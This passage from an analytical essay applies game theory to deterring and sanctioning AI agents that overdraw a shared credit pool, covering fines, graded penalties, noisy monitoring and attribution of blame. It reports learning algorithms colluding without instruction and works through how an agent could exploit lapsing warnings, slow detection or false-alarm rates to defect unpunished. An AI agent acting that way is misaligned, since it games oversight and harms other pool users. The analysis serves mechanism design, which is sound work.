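Many readers take this to show that a fine turns an obligation into a service that parents feel free to buy. Gneezy and Rustichini put more weight on what parents learned from the fine. The parents' contract did not mention lateness, so they could not rule out that a centre would eventually exclude a child whose parents often came late. The fine gave them reason to believe that nothing worse would happen. This would also explain why lateness did not fall when the fine ended, since the parents had learned that the centre was lenient.

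The finding may not be general. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2020) surveyed people about a similar situation. Respondents expected to be late less often when there was a fine, and returned to their earlier answers when it was removed. The fine did little to displace social motives. However, the respondents were recruited through Amazon's platform for paid online tasks and were asked about imagined lateness. People may find it easier to predict that a fine would deter them than to notice that it has made them feel entitled to be late.

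A sanction deters an agent that only maximises its payoff if it outweighs the gain from defecting. A fine of half a job in the credit pool would still leave such an agent a profit of about half a job from defecting, but it would have defected without the fine too. A fine can *increase* defection only if something else was holding the agent back, such as a vaguer and more serious threat, or a disposition to cooperate. Models like the Claude versions in Affonso's games might have such a disposition, since they often cooperated even in the last round. A posted fine might suggest to such a model that overdrawing is acceptable as long as it pays the fine.

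Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a very large fine would have stopped parents from coming late. A day-care centre could also have kept the small fine and announced that children whose parents were repeatedly late would lose their place. Parents could then no longer assume that the fine was the worst outcome.

### Why lasting commons begin with small penalties

Elinor Ostrom found graded sanctions in many long-lived commons. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she describes Japanese villages that shared mountain land. A guard who caught someone breaking the rules might demand a little money or sake, while persistent offenders could face ostracism and, in the extreme, banishment. Fines in the Spanish irrigation communities she studied were also low compared with what a farmer could gain by stealing water in a drought.

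Ostrom thought a small penalty could work because most offenders usually kept the rules and had given in to an unusual temptation. The penalty reminded them that others had noticed, whereas a heavy fine on someone in difficulty might cause resentment and make later compliance less likely. It also reassured other users, many of whom were willing to follow the rules as long as others did, because each offence that came to light showed them that someone was keeping watch.

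Frequent monitoring only partly explains this. Li and colleagues point out that if defecting gains an offender g, and the offender has a chance p of being caught and losing S, cooperation is the better choice when pS is greater than g. For a gain of 1, a loss of just over 1.1 is enough if p is 0.9, but the loss must exceed 10 if p is 0.1. Good monitoring therefore allows much lower penalties. Yet even with certain detection, S has to exceed g, and many first penalties in Ostrom's cases did not. Either those users cared about more than the immediate payoff, or the first penalty mattered because of what might follow it.

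Raising the fine might not have helped much in any case. Li and colleagues review a model by Franz Weissing and Ostrom in which one farmer can steal water and the next in line can pay a cost to monitor. If the fine goes up, the second farmer monitors less often, because less monitoring is enough to deter theft. Theft settles at the rate at which the expected reward for monitoring equals its cost. With the payoffs Li and colleagues describe, that rate depends on the cost of monitoring, its chance of success and the monitor's reward, but not on the fine.

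### Should repeat offenders pay more?

Stigler offers an economic argument for escalation. A first-time offender may have acted almost by accident and be unlikely to reoffend, so a heavy penalty, which is costly to impose, achieves little. He compares sentencing to statistical inference, because a longer record gives a better estimate of a person's tendency to offend.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly repeated offences can identify a habitual offender. Suppose nine agents in ten overdraw by accident on 1% of days, and the tenth overdraws on 5% of days because it is badly configured or its owner encourages it. If an agent picked at random overdraws on a given day, the chance that it is the habitual offender is 36%. After two days in a row the chance is 74%, and after three it is 93%. A penalty that rises with each offence would therefore fall mostly on the agent that needs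 deterring.

The main argument against escalation is that a penalty saved for the second offence does nothing to deter the first. Emons (2003), in *A Note on the Optimal Punishment for Repeat Offenders*, models people who can offend twice and whose wealth limits their total penalty. The best policy in that model is to take an offender's entire wealth for the first offence and nothing for the second. An agent with a limited deposit is in a similar position. If it has 1.2 jobs on deposit and can gain 1 by defecting, losing the whole deposit in the next round counts as a loss of 1.08, which is enough to deter it. If the enforcer takes only 0.4 for a first offence and reserves 0.8 for a second, the first offence is profitable.

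Emons's policy leaves an offender with nothing more to lose, which is harmless only if the first penalty deters almost everyone. The two arguments thus make different assumptions about why offences happen. Escalation protects agents that mean to cooperate if most offences are accidents, but if most are calculated, it lets every agent offend once for a light penalty, and an agent that can change its name can do this several times.

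### An escalating prisoner's dilemma

*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) gives a simple model of escalation for human and AI agents inside firms. It uses the original prisoner's dilemma, in which payoffs are years in jail, so lower is better. Two players who cooperate serve 1 year each, and defecting saves a player exactly 1 year whatever the other does.

Each player has a counter, k, of past defections. (This k is unrelated to the length of a punishment.) A player that defects serves an additional λk years, where λ sets how steeply the penalty rises. Once λk is greater than 1, the penalty exceeds the saving, and cooperating is better whatever the other player does. If λ = 0.5 and the counter starts at zero and goes up after each defection, successive defections have the following results:

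| Defection | Added penalty | Net saving |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 year |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 years |
| Third | 1 | none |
| Fourth | 1.5 | −0.5 years |

A player can therefore save 1.5 years before the rule takes effect. Harré argues that forward-looking agents, and AI systems in particular, will avoid building up penalties from the start, even if the first violations bring only small ones. The model's payoffs do not support this, because a player incurs the penalty only when it defects again. A player with a bad record who cooperates from then on serves the same 1 year per round as a player with a clean record. A forward-looking player would defect twice and then stop, or keep those two defections for rounds in which it gains unusually much by defecting.

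The argument holds only if a bad record is a disadvantage even if the player never deliberately defects again. The record might increase the penalty for an accidental defection or lead others to refuse to deal with the player. Alternatively, the rule could impose more than 1 year for every defection, including the first, but then it would deter defection without escalation.

Harré also suggests letting the counter decline over time, so that occasional lapses do not count against an agent forever. That would be fairer to agents that make mistakes, but once the counter had fallen, an agent could defect again and receive only a light sanction.

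### A warning that lapses

Under a common rule, the first offence brings a warning that carries no penalty, a second offence while the warning is in force brings a heavy sanction, and the warning lapses after m rounds without an offence. An agent that cooperates for m rounds after each defection can therefore defect once every m + 1 rounds without being penalised.

Suppose warnings in the two-agent credit pool lapse after nine clean days. An agent that defects every tenth day gains 1 job each time, while the other agent loses 2. If four agents sharing a larger pool all do this on different days, one of them overdraws on four days out of ten, yet none receives more than a warning. Making the second sanction harsher therefore changes nothing. A longer warning period makes these defections rarer, but even a warning that never lapses allows each agent one.

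To close the gap, the first offence has to cost the agent at least what it gains. The designer can do this in several ways, shown here for a gain of 1, δ = 0.9 and m = 9:

- **Recover the gain along with the warning.** Taking back 1 job the next day is slightly too little, because the agent has had the use of it for a day. Taking back 1.11 is enough.
- **Make the warning period itself costly.** A reduced allowance that costs the agent 0.18 jobs a day for nine days has the same effect. This is the condition at the start of the section again, with a small s and a long k.
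- **Skip the warning at random.** If a first offence has a one-in-nine chance of bringing a sanction of 10 jobs the next day, the expected loss equals the gain. The agent must not be able to predict which offences will be treated this way.

Accidents can close the gap as well. Suppose each agent has a 2% chance per day of overdrawing by mistake. An agent under warning then risks the heavy sanction every day until the warning lapses. If that sanction takes about 10 jobs from the agent, the risk over nine days is equivalent to losing about 1 job. That is enough for a warning with no penalty of its own to deter a deliberate defection. This may partly explain why small first penalties worked in commons where anyone could have a bad season. However, an honest agent that makes two mistakes within nine days also loses the 10 jobs. If the chance of a mistake is only 1%, the heavy sanction would have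 to take almost 19 jobs to deter defection, slightly more than permanent exclusion from the pool would.

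## What happens when defection is missed, noticed late or wrongly inferred?

The conditions for deterrence given so far assume that agents punish every defection in the next round and punish nothing else. Monitoring is rarely good enough for that. Suppose the agents sharing the credit pool cannot see one another's use and know only when the pool runs out. If it runs out early, an agent may have overdrawn, or the data service may have refilled it with fewer credits than usual.

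### Price wars without cheating

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyses this problem for a cartel whose firms agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm sees its own output and the market price, but not the other firms' output or the state of demand. The firms therefore agree that whenever the price falls below a trigger price, they will all switch to Cournot output, the amount that maximises each firm's own profit given what the others produce. This is the cartel's version of mutual defection. After a fixed number of periods, the firms restrict output again.

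No firm ever cheats in this equilibrium, but weak demand still sets off price wars from time to time. In an example with weekly prices, weak demand pushes the price below the trigger in 2.5% of normal weeks, and each price war lasts ten weeks. The cartel therefore has about one price war a year and spends a fifth of its time in price wars. Green and Porter say these figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American railway freight cartel of the 1880s.

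Firms respond to low prices with a price war even though each can work out that the others have complied. If they ignored low prices, each could overproduce without risk, and the agreement would collapse. Once a price war has begun, no firm gains by restricting output alone.

Learning algorithms can develop similar behaviour. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues put Q-learning algorithms, which learn the most rewarding actions by trial and error, into a market adapted from Green and Porter's. Given enough time, the algorithms learned to collude without being told to and without communicating. They started price wars after both deviations and bad demand shocks. These wars were harshest at the start and then faded.

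Green and Porter's firms all see the same price, so they always agree on whether a price war is under way. Cooperation is harder when each agent has only its own unreliable log. An agent that believes the others are cooperating will attribute a suspicious entry to error. Retaliating would look like a defection to the others and might start a punishment, so the agent does better not to retaliate. If every agent reasons this way, nobody punishes a first defection, and the threat of punishment fails to deter it. A log that all the agents can read avoids this problem, even if it contains mistakes.

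### Detection and false alarm rates

Two numbers are enough to describe a shared but unreliable signal. The detection rate, p, is the chance per round that a defection triggers punishment. The false alarm rate, q, is the chance that punishment starts when nobody defected. The punishment is again k rounds of mutual defection.

Let V be the total value of being in a cooperative round, over and above what mutual defection forever would pay. The agent gets ℓ now. Next round, cooperation continues with probability 1 − q. With probability q a false alarm postpones it by k rounds, which reduces its value to δ^k V. So

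V = ℓ + δ[(1 − q)V + qδ^k V].

Collecting the terms in V gives V = ℓ/[1 − δ + δq(1 − δ^k)]. Multiplying by 1 − δ turns this total into an average per round:

(1 − δ)ℓ/[1 − δ + δq(1 − δ^k)].

Without false alarms, the average is ℓ, the full gain from cooperation. Green and Porter derive an expression of the same form for a firm's profits.

An agent that defects gains g and raises the chance of punishment from q to p. A punishment costs it δ(1 − δ^k)V, because cooperation resumes k rounds later than it would have continued. Defecting does not pay when

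g ≤ δ(p − q)(1 − δ^k)ℓ/[1 − δ + δq(1 − δ^k)].

When p = 1 and q = 0, this condition is the same as the earlier one for limited retaliation. The table shows the condition applied to the credit pool with g = ℓ = 1, δ = 0.95, p = 0.9 and q = 0.05. In this example, the expected loss must be at least 1 to deter defection.

| Punishment length k | Expected loss from defecting | Share of the gain from cooperation that survives |
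|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 95% |
| 2 | 1.44 | 92% |
| 3 | 2.03 | 88% |
| 5 | 3.01 | 82% |
| 10 | 4.69 | 72% |
| Permanent | 8.28 | 51% |

Punishment must last at least two rounds to deter defection. Permanent punishment also deters it, but loses almost half the gain from cooperation, because a false alarm ends cooperation for good after 20 rounds on average. Each extra round of punishment reduces the share of the gain that is kept, so for a given p and q the best length is the shortest that deters defection.

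Some of the loss is unavoidable. Since defecting raises the chance of punishment by p − q, each punishment must cost an agent at least g/(p − q) to deter it. False alarms impose that cost on cooperating agents with probability q per round. If the punishment is just long enough, the average loss per round is therefore

gq/(p − q), or equivalently g/(p/q − 1).

In the example, this loss is 1/17 of the gain from cooperation, so agents could keep at most about 94% of the gain. They could reach that figure by adding the second round of punishment at random in a third of cases. The loss depends on the temptation to defect and on how many times more likely an alarm is after a defection than after cooperation. It doesn't depend on the discount factor, so even very patient agents bear it.

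A group can reduce the temptation to defect by asking its members for less restraint. In *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies* (1981 working paper; journal article 1983), Porter finds that a cartel's best output is generally higher than the output that would maximise its joint profit in a single period. Green and Porter explain that the firms give up some profit in normal times so that price wars can be rarer and shorter. The best output never falls as demand becomes more variable or as firms join the cartel, and with very many firms it reaches the Cournot level, which is what firms would produce without colluding. Agents sharing a pool could likewise set their official shares slightly above the ideal, so that each agent would gain less by exceeding its share.

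### Late detection

An agent that nobody catches at once can go on defecting. Suppose monitoring is accurate but slow, so that defection pays for d + 1 rounds before a punishment of k rounds begins. The agent gains g(1 + δ + … + δ^d) and then loses ℓ(δ^(d+1) + … + δ^(d+k)). Summing both series and cancelling 1 − δ, defecting does not pay when

g(1 − δ^(d+1)) ≤ ℓδ^(d+1)(1 − δ^k).

For the credit pool with δ = 0.9, the shortest sufficient punishment grows quickly:

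| Extra rounds before punishment, d | Shortest sufficient punishment |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 |
| 5 | 21 |
| 6 | no length is enough |

Even permanent punishment deters overdrawing only if δ^(d+1) is at least g/(g + ℓ), which is 1/2 here. If an agent with a δ of 0.9 can overdraw for seven rounds before it is punished, it gains more than all later cooperation is worth to it.

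Most of this comes from the extra rounds of gain. If an agent overdraws only once and the others notice two days later than usual, two rounds of punishment still deter it, because the extra two days of discounting reduce the loss from punishment only from 1.71 to 1.39. A delay therefore matters much more when the agent can defect again before the others notice.

The victim also loses more when detection is slow. With d = 2, an agent that cooperates while the other overdraws finishes no jobs for three days, then faces five days of mutual defection. Faster detection would spare it two of the days without finished jobs and three of the days of mutual defection. If the logs arrive late but are complete, an enforcer can fine the defector afterwards for the whole period. A fine of 3.72 jobs, collected on the fourth day, outweighs three days of gains, and a fine of about 11 jobs outweighs seven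 days of gains.

### What an enforcer must charge

The condition from Li and colleagues, that the chance of detection multiplied by the sanction must exceed the gain, assumes that the enforcer never sanctions an innocent agent. If it sometimes does, cooperating no longer protects an agent completely, and only the difference p − q deters. For a sanction s that the enforcer collects in the next round, the rule becomes

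g ≤ δ(p − q)s.

The gain from defecting and the chance of detection must be measured over the same period. Suppose an enforcer has a 10% chance per day of catching an overdraw worth 1 job, makes no false accusations, and fines an agent 5 jobs the first time the agent is caught. Over thirty days of daily overdrawing, the chance of being caught at least once is 96%. Comparing that monthly chance of a 5-job fine with the daily gain of 1 job would wrongly suggest that the fine is large enough. An agent that stops when caught, or after thirty days, overdraws for 9.6 days on average, so it gains 9.6 jobs and loses an expected 4.8 to the fine. The fine has to be above 10 jobs to outweigh the gain, which is also the result of dividing the daily gain of 1 job by the daily detection chance of 0.1.

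Discounting doesn't change this equivalence. If an agent plans to defect until the enforcer catches it, its expected gain and expected fine both grow by the same factor, 1/[1 − δ(1 − p)]. A fine too small to deter one day of defection is therefore too small to deter a longer run, unless the enforcer increases it for each day the agent overdrew.

A larger fine can make up for a low detection rate only if false alarms are even rarer than detections. At δ = 0.95, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.05, a fine of 1.24 jobs is enough, and a cooperating agent loses an average of 0.06 jobs a day to fines for overdraws it did not make. If p falls to 0.1 and q stays at 0.05, the fine must be about 21 jobs. A cooperating agent then loses just over 1 job a day, which is more than it gains from cooperation over mutual defection. If the enforcer returned the fines to the group, false alarms would only move jobs between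 agents, but each agent would then gain from falsely reporting the others.

### How one error echoes

Tit-for-tat keeps no record of why a punishment began. Suppose A and B both play it, and a fault makes A overdraw on day one. On day two, B copies the overdraw while A copies B's earlier cooperation. On day three, A overdraws and B cooperates.

| Day | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects by mistake | cooperates |
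| 2 | cooperates | defects |
| 3 | defects | cooperates |
| 4 | cooperates | defects |

The alternation continues until another error interrupts it, and meanwhile each agent averages 1.5 jobs a day instead of 2. The next error is equally likely to help or harm. If the agent due to defect cooperates by mistake, both return to cooperation. If the agent due to cooperate defects by mistake, both defect until a further error restarts the alternation.

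In the long run, two such agents spend a quarter of their time in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection. These shares stay the same however rare errors are, because rarer errors lengthen all the spells in the same proportion. The average is 1.5 jobs a day, halfway between the averages for mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

Generous tit-for-tat breaks the chain of retaliation by sometimes answering a defection with cooperation. If r is the probability of letting a defection pass, the chain ends with probability r at each step, and one error leads to (1 − r)/r retaliations on average.

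Too much generosity invites defection. In the credit pool, defecting gains an agent 1 job today, and a retaliation costs it 2 jobs tomorrow whichever action it takes then (1 instead of 3, or 0 instead of 2). The agent is deterred when 1 ≤ 2δ(1 − r), so

r ≤ 1 − 1/(2δ).

At δ = 0.9, an agent can overlook up to 44% of defections. At that rate, an error causes 1.25 retaliations on average, whereas strict tit-for-tat keeps retaliating until the next error.

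Setting r exactly at this limit also makes tit-for-tat's threat to retaliate credible. Below the limit, an agent facing generous tit-for-tat always does better by cooperating, even when its own strategy calls for retaliation. At the limit, it does equally well by cooperating or defecting, so it loses nothing by retaliating as often as the strategy requires. Slantchev's finding that strict tit-for-tat is subgame-perfect only at δ = 1/2 is the special case where r is zero.

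An agent can also wait for two defections in a row before it retaliates, a strategy called tit-for-two-tats. A single error then triggers no retaliation. But an opponent can overdraw every other day without provoking it. The opponent earns 3 jobs on the days it overdraws and 2 on the others, while the patient agent earns 0 and 2. Random generosity avoids this weakness because the opponent cannot know which defections will go unanswered. The agent that made the mistake can also end the cycle of retaliation by accepting one retaliation without answering it, which game theorists call contrition.

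If both agents read the same log, limited retaliation does not set off further retaliation, because each recognises the other's defections during the k rounds as part of the punishment.

### How people play when actions sometimes go wrong

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested how people handle this problem. In the laboratory, 384 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each chosen action with a probability of 1/8. Players saw the other player's resulting action, but not the one they had intended.

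Cooperating cost a player something and gave the other player a larger benefit. In four treatments with this error rate, the benefit was 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 4 times the cost. Once participants had gained experience, they cooperated in 32%, 49%, 61% and 59% of rounds, respectively.

The p and q model helps to explain the gap between the first treatment and the rest. Suppose both players defect forever as soon as either is seen to defect. The chance that at least one action in a round comes out as a defection is 0.23 when both intend to cooperate (q) and 0.89 when one intends to defect (p). At δ = 7/8, the deterrence condition then requires the benefit to be at least 1.57 times the cost. The ratio is just below that in the first treatment and above it in the other three.

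In those three treatments, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones, and the successful strategies were lenient, meaning they did not retaliate for a first defection. Many were also forgiving and tried to return to cooperation after a punishment. But play varied widely, and some participants defected throughout.

When the benefit of cooperation is four times its cost, one round of mutual defection after any visible defection is enough of a deterrent. Forgiving after that round preserves 83% of the gain from cooperation, while permanent punishment would preserve 38%. Leniency, which means waiting for a second defection before punishing, instead gives a player better evidence that the first was not an accident.

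### How much evidence to require

In an equilibrium that deters every agent, nobody defects, so every alarm is false, as in Green and Porter's cartel. Even if agents defected on 1% of days, an alarm that went off on 90% of days with a defection (p = 0.9) and 5% of days without one (q = 0.05) would be correct only 15% of the time. If agents punished only those who had probably defected, they would ignore such alarms and defections would go unpunished. For sanctions to deter defection, an alarm must be much more likely after a defection than without one, which means the ratio p/q must be high.

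A conflict with fairness remains. An operator that suspends named agents may be unwilling to accept that most of the agents it suspends are innocent, even if the rule benefits all of them on average. The operator can reduce this conflict by improving the evidence. Suppose two logs each detect 90% of overdraws and raise false alarms on 5% of days, and their errors are independent. The table also includes a rule that acts only on extreme readings, and the rates for that rule are invented. All rows use g = ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.95.

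| Evidence required | p | q | Shortest sufficient punishment | Share of the gain from cooperation that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm in either log | 0.99 | 0.0975 | 2 | 85% |
| An alarm in one particular log | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2 | 92% |
| Alarms in both logs | 0.81 | 0.0025 | 2 | 99.5% |
| An extreme reading | 0.20 | 0.002 | 7 | 98.9% |

Requiring both logs almost eliminates the harm from false alarms and keeps the punishment at two rounds. The benefit depends on the logs having independent errors. If both take their times from the same faulty clock, the second log adds little.

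The rule in the last row has the longest punishment but preserves more cooperation than either rule that needs only one alarm. The shortest sufficient length is best for a given standard of evidence, but a designer who can also choose the standard may do better with a stricter one and a longer punishment. According to the extracts from Pearce (1992) in *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2010), Porter found that a cartel choosing both the trigger price and the length of the price war often does best to make the war permanent. This may seem to contradict the case for short punishments, but that case takes the standard of evidence as fixed. Pearce notes that punishing a wider range of signals more mildly usually loses some cooperation, because the wider range separates good conduct from bad less well.

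In *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986) drop the requirement that a punishment be a fixed spell of Cournot output. They show that some of the best equilibria that treat all firms alike need only two levels of output and two ranges of prices. After each period, the latest price determines whether the firms start the best equilibrium or the worst one. The length of a punishment therefore depends on the prices that appear while it lasts.

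A strict standard combined with a severe punishment has drawbacks that these models leave out. Under the last rule in the table, four out of five defections go unpunished. That does no harm if the threat deters every agent, but badly configured agents may overdraw anyway, leaving their victims with little protection. The designer must also estimate p and q in the far tail of the data, where there are few observations.

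Evidence can also build up over time. With one log, two false alarms in a row occur about once every 420 days, compared with once every 20 days for a single false alarm. An agent that overdraws every day sets off two alarms in a row after 2.35 days on average, more than a day later than the first alarm usually comes. An agent that overdraws every other day will rarely set off two in a row.

Counting alarms over a longer window catches that pattern. An honest agent has three or more alarms in about 1% of ten-day windows, while an agent that overdraws every other day has them in 99%. An agent might instead overdraw only twice in each window. This is risky because a false alarm on any of the other eight days can be the third alarm, and such an agent reaches three alarms in about 28% of windows.

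## Who identifies the defector and carries out the sanction?

A reliable alarm shows that somebody overdrew, but imposing a sanction also requires identifying who was responsible. Suppose a burst of requests from a booking firm's agent leaves the credit pool short. That agent was working on a subtask for a travel company's agent, which the company had told to finish by noon no matter what. Both agents run on the same language model. The two agents, the two firms and the model's developer may all have contributed to the shortfall.

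### What identifiers and logs establish

An agent identifier links an action to a particular agent. Cryptographically generated identifiers can be unique without a central issuer, according to *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026). A version tag only narrows the search, because agents from the same release may share it.

Knowing which agent acted isn't enough to know whom it was acting for. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) points out that several agents may share a device and that one agent may hand a subtask to another. Records therefore need to show on whose authority each agent acts. However, *AI Identity* (2026) finds no technical standard that covers the whole process of delegation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* (2026), a memo based on a workshop with the Brookings Institution, recommends standardised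 agent identifiers and registries of models.

Even good records may be split between organisations. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) describes a victim that sees the harmful actions but not the account behind them, and a model vendor that has logs for every account but cannot tell which session caused the harm. Its example is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in the evaluation that had produced it. Nobody could attribute the attack until the two investigations connected.

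Chocron and colleagues propose tracing an agent to its account by putting a distinctive string, such as an unusual reference code, into text the agent will read. An authorised investigator plants the string and asks the vendor to search for it in logs from a narrow time window. A match identifies the account, which the vendor can then warn, throttle or suspend. Because an operator could filter out odd strings, the researchers also build markers from content the agent needs for its task, such as a web page's combination of subject, layout and style. The method requires a vendor that keeps logs and cooperates, so it doesn't cover operators who run a model on their own machines.

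A tamper-evident log stores a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry, which exposes any later change but cannot show that the entry was accurate when it was made. If a faulty clock dates Monday's credits to Tuesday, the fingerprint will still match the false entry.

### Tracing causes

Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, tries to calculate who caused a violation. The proposed Adaptive Accountability Framework tests whether an agent's action helps predict a later event and, if it does, records a causal link. An agent's responsibility is its weighted share of all the causal chains from agents' actions to the violation. A chain of n links has weight 0.8^n, so more direct causes count for more.

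Suppose, in the example above, that the booking agent's requests are one link away from the shortfall and the travel agent's delegation is two links away. Their weights are 0.8 and 0.64, so the booking agent is 56% responsible and the travel agent 44%. The formula divides responsibility only among agents, so the travel company's instruction to finish no matter what gets no share. The two agents would still receive all the blame if the data service had also supplied too few credits that morning.

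Prediction can also be mistaken for causation. Two agents running the same model may both make large requests on busy mornings, and if one usually acts slightly earlier, its requests will help predict the other's without causing them. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, warn that shared training data and similar designs can make independent agents look coordinated.

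Alqithami tested the framework in 87,480 simulated runs of two games, one about sharing a limited resource and one about contributing to a common fund. The framework reduced violations in 96% of settings, by a median of 11.9%, compared with the same kind of learning agents without it. In runs where 10% of the agents were planted offenders, it ranked an offender as most responsible 97% of the time, but this figure excludes cases where it produced no score. The median delay before an alarm was 71 steps. If each step were a round in the credit pool, even permanent punishment after that delay would deter only agents with a δ of at least 0.99.

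Switching parts of the framework off shows which of them mattered. These are the violation rates for 50 agents sharing a resource, with no planted offenders:

| Version | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| No framework | 0.754 |
| Penalties only | 0.754 |
| Everything except attribution | 0.754 |
| Patches only | 0.627 |
| Full framework | 0.626 |
| Hard limit on every agent | 0 |

A patch is a small program that is loaded into an agent and blocks actions that would break the rule. The improvement therefore came from preventing particular agents from breaking the rule, and attribution helped by identifying those agents. Alqithami concludes that penalties in proportion to responsibility are enough to contain violations, but these results do not support that conclusion. A hard limit on every agent ended violations and gave the highest total welfare without needing attribution. An operator that can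 block overdraws outright may not need sanctions.

The full framework's advantage also shrank as the group grew, to 1.5% with 500 agents and no planted offenders. The simulations used an event log without cryptographic protection, so they did not test whether agents could forge the evidence.

One possible reason the penalties failed is that the framework divides each one among the offenders. The mathematical argument that they work compares an offender's gain with the whole penalty, but each offender bears only its share. Suppose three agents each gain 1 job by overdrawing together. At δ = 0.9, a fine of 1.11 jobs deters a single agent, but if the three split it equally, each loses only 0.37 jobs, which is less than it gained. To deter them, the enforcer has to fine each agent the full 1.11 jobs, however small its part in the shortfall.

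### Agent, model or deployer

A sanction works best on whoever can change the behaviour. Idowu and colleagues suggest that auditors replay an episode under altered conditions, which could help find that party. If the travel agent still causes overdraws when given neutral instructions, the fault probably lies in the model or the software around it. If the overdraws stop, the original instructions were at least part of the cause.

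| Who bears the sanction | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The running agent, through a day's suspension | The agent takes its future access into account | The owner starts a replacement that behaves the same way |
| The model, through a ban on one version | Many agents using it offend under ordinary instructions | Owners whose agents behaved well lose access too |
| The deployer, through a fine | Its instructions, permissions or settings led to the offence | It cannot pay, or does not mind paying |

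*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples in which the sanction falls on somebody other than the agent. In one, a household robot ignores its owner's request for a beer and goes to recharge, so the owner complains to the manufacturer and claims a reimbursement. In another, a driverless car always speeds because its owner wants everyone to see that the fines don't matter to him. Fining him more often would only help him make his point, whereas taking the car off the road would stop the speeding.

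For a shared pool, the deployer is usually the best party to hold responsible. It chooses the model, writes the instructions and can cap its agent's requests, and it may have money to lose. If the model was at fault, the deployer can try to recover the cost from the developer. Idowu and colleagues object that holding deployers responsible may penalise organisations for behaviour they never programmed. That objection is strongest when the deployer had no practical way to prevent the behaviour. A firm whose misconfigured agent floods another company's service could have limited the agent's requests, and the prospect of a fine gives firms a reason to set such limits.

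*AI Identity* finds that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the EU's AI Act does not assign responsibility when a delegated agent exceeds its mandate. Companies sharing a pool would therefore benefit from naming the responsible party in their contract. The Cooperative AI Foundation memo recommends liability rules, insurance and procurement standards, all of which act mainly on organisations. The foundation's announcement of a follow-up seminar, *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), still lists the question of which actors should carry out the memo's proposals.

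### What counts as a cost to software

Idowu and colleagues divide sanctions on agents into three kinds:

- **Reward:** a lower score during training, or a lower reputation that brings the agent fewer valuable transactions.
- **Capability:** the loss of a tool, a communication channel or shared memory.
- **Participation:** restriction to a limited market, removal for a fixed time, or permanent exclusion.

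A reward penalty affects an agent that learns from its rewards. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations by Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024) in which pricing algorithms learned to collude, and collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty for above-average prices increased. A language model agent whose weights are fixed will not learn from a lower score that it never sees. To influence its choices, the sanction has to appear in the text it reads, as a posted rule or a record of past penalties, and the agent has to take that information into account.

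An agent whose only task ends at noon loses nothing if the enforcer suspends it the next day, although its owner may. Similarly, a fine has little effect on an agent that has no budget and no instruction to save money. Restrictions on capability or participation protect other users even if they don't deter the agent, because it cannot overdraw while it has no access.

### The cost of punishing

Under limited retaliation, the punishers need no extra motive, because defecting is already their best response while everyone else defects. They may need one to punish a single offender, because doing so can leave them worse off. Refusing to trade with an offender, for instance, means giving up profitable trades.

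Suppose one of four agents overdraws, and any of the other three can punish it by giving up 0.5 jobs. If the punishment deters later overdraws that would take 0.3 jobs from each of the three, it saves them 0.9 jobs in total, but an agent that punishes alone gives up more than it saves for itself. If the punishment saves each of them 0.6 jobs, an agent would punish if it were sure that nobody else would, but it does better if another agent punishes, so each has a reason to wait. This is the second-order free-rider problem, in which an agent that leaves the punishing to others benefits from the deterrence without giving up any jobs.

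The group could threaten to punish anyone who fails to punish. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) explains how earlier theorists built chains of such threats for players who do not discount the future. Each threatened punishment lasts long enough to enforce the one before it, but this can fail when players discount the future.

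Suppose each round of punishment costs the offender 1 job and each punisher 2, and δ is 0.9. Two rounds deter the original offence. A punisher that refuses saves 2 + 1.8 = 3.8 jobs, so the others must threaten it with six rounds of punishment. Carrying out that threat would cost each of them 9.4 jobs, more than the 9 each would lose by refusing and being punished forever. They would therefore not carry it out, and without that threat nobody has a reason to punish the original offender.

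Fudenberg and Maskin solve this by rewarding the punishers. The group punishes the offender for a set number of rounds, then returns to cooperation on terms that favour those who did the punishing. In the example, each punisher gives up 3.8 jobs over two rounds. A bonus of b jobs in every later round is worth δ²b/(1 − δ), or 8.1b, when the punishment starts. A bonus of 0.47 jobs a round therefore makes up for the loss, provided that an agent forfeits the bonus if it refuses to punish. At δ = 0.99 the bonus need only be 0.04, because a more patient agent gives more weight to gains in later rounds.

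With more than two players, the proof uses a condition called full dimensionality, which roughly means that the group can raise some players' payoffs without also raising everyone else's. Agents that divide a pool can meet this condition by setting unequal quotas. If a fixed rule always gave every agent the same payoff, the offender would receive the bonus too. The proof doesn't need the condition for two players, because each can hold down the other's payoff for the set number of rounds.

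The arrangement works only if everyone can see who helped punish. The bonus also has to be close to what an agent loses by punishing. In the example, a bonus well above 0.47 jobs would let agents gain from punishing an innocent agent if they could convince the others that it had defected.

### Peers or a central enforcer

A central enforcer removes the free-rider problem among the agents, because one party has the job of punishing and everyone can share the burden of supporting it. *Institutional AI* describes a "governance graph" that sets out who may act, what the institution observes, which actions are penalized, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed.

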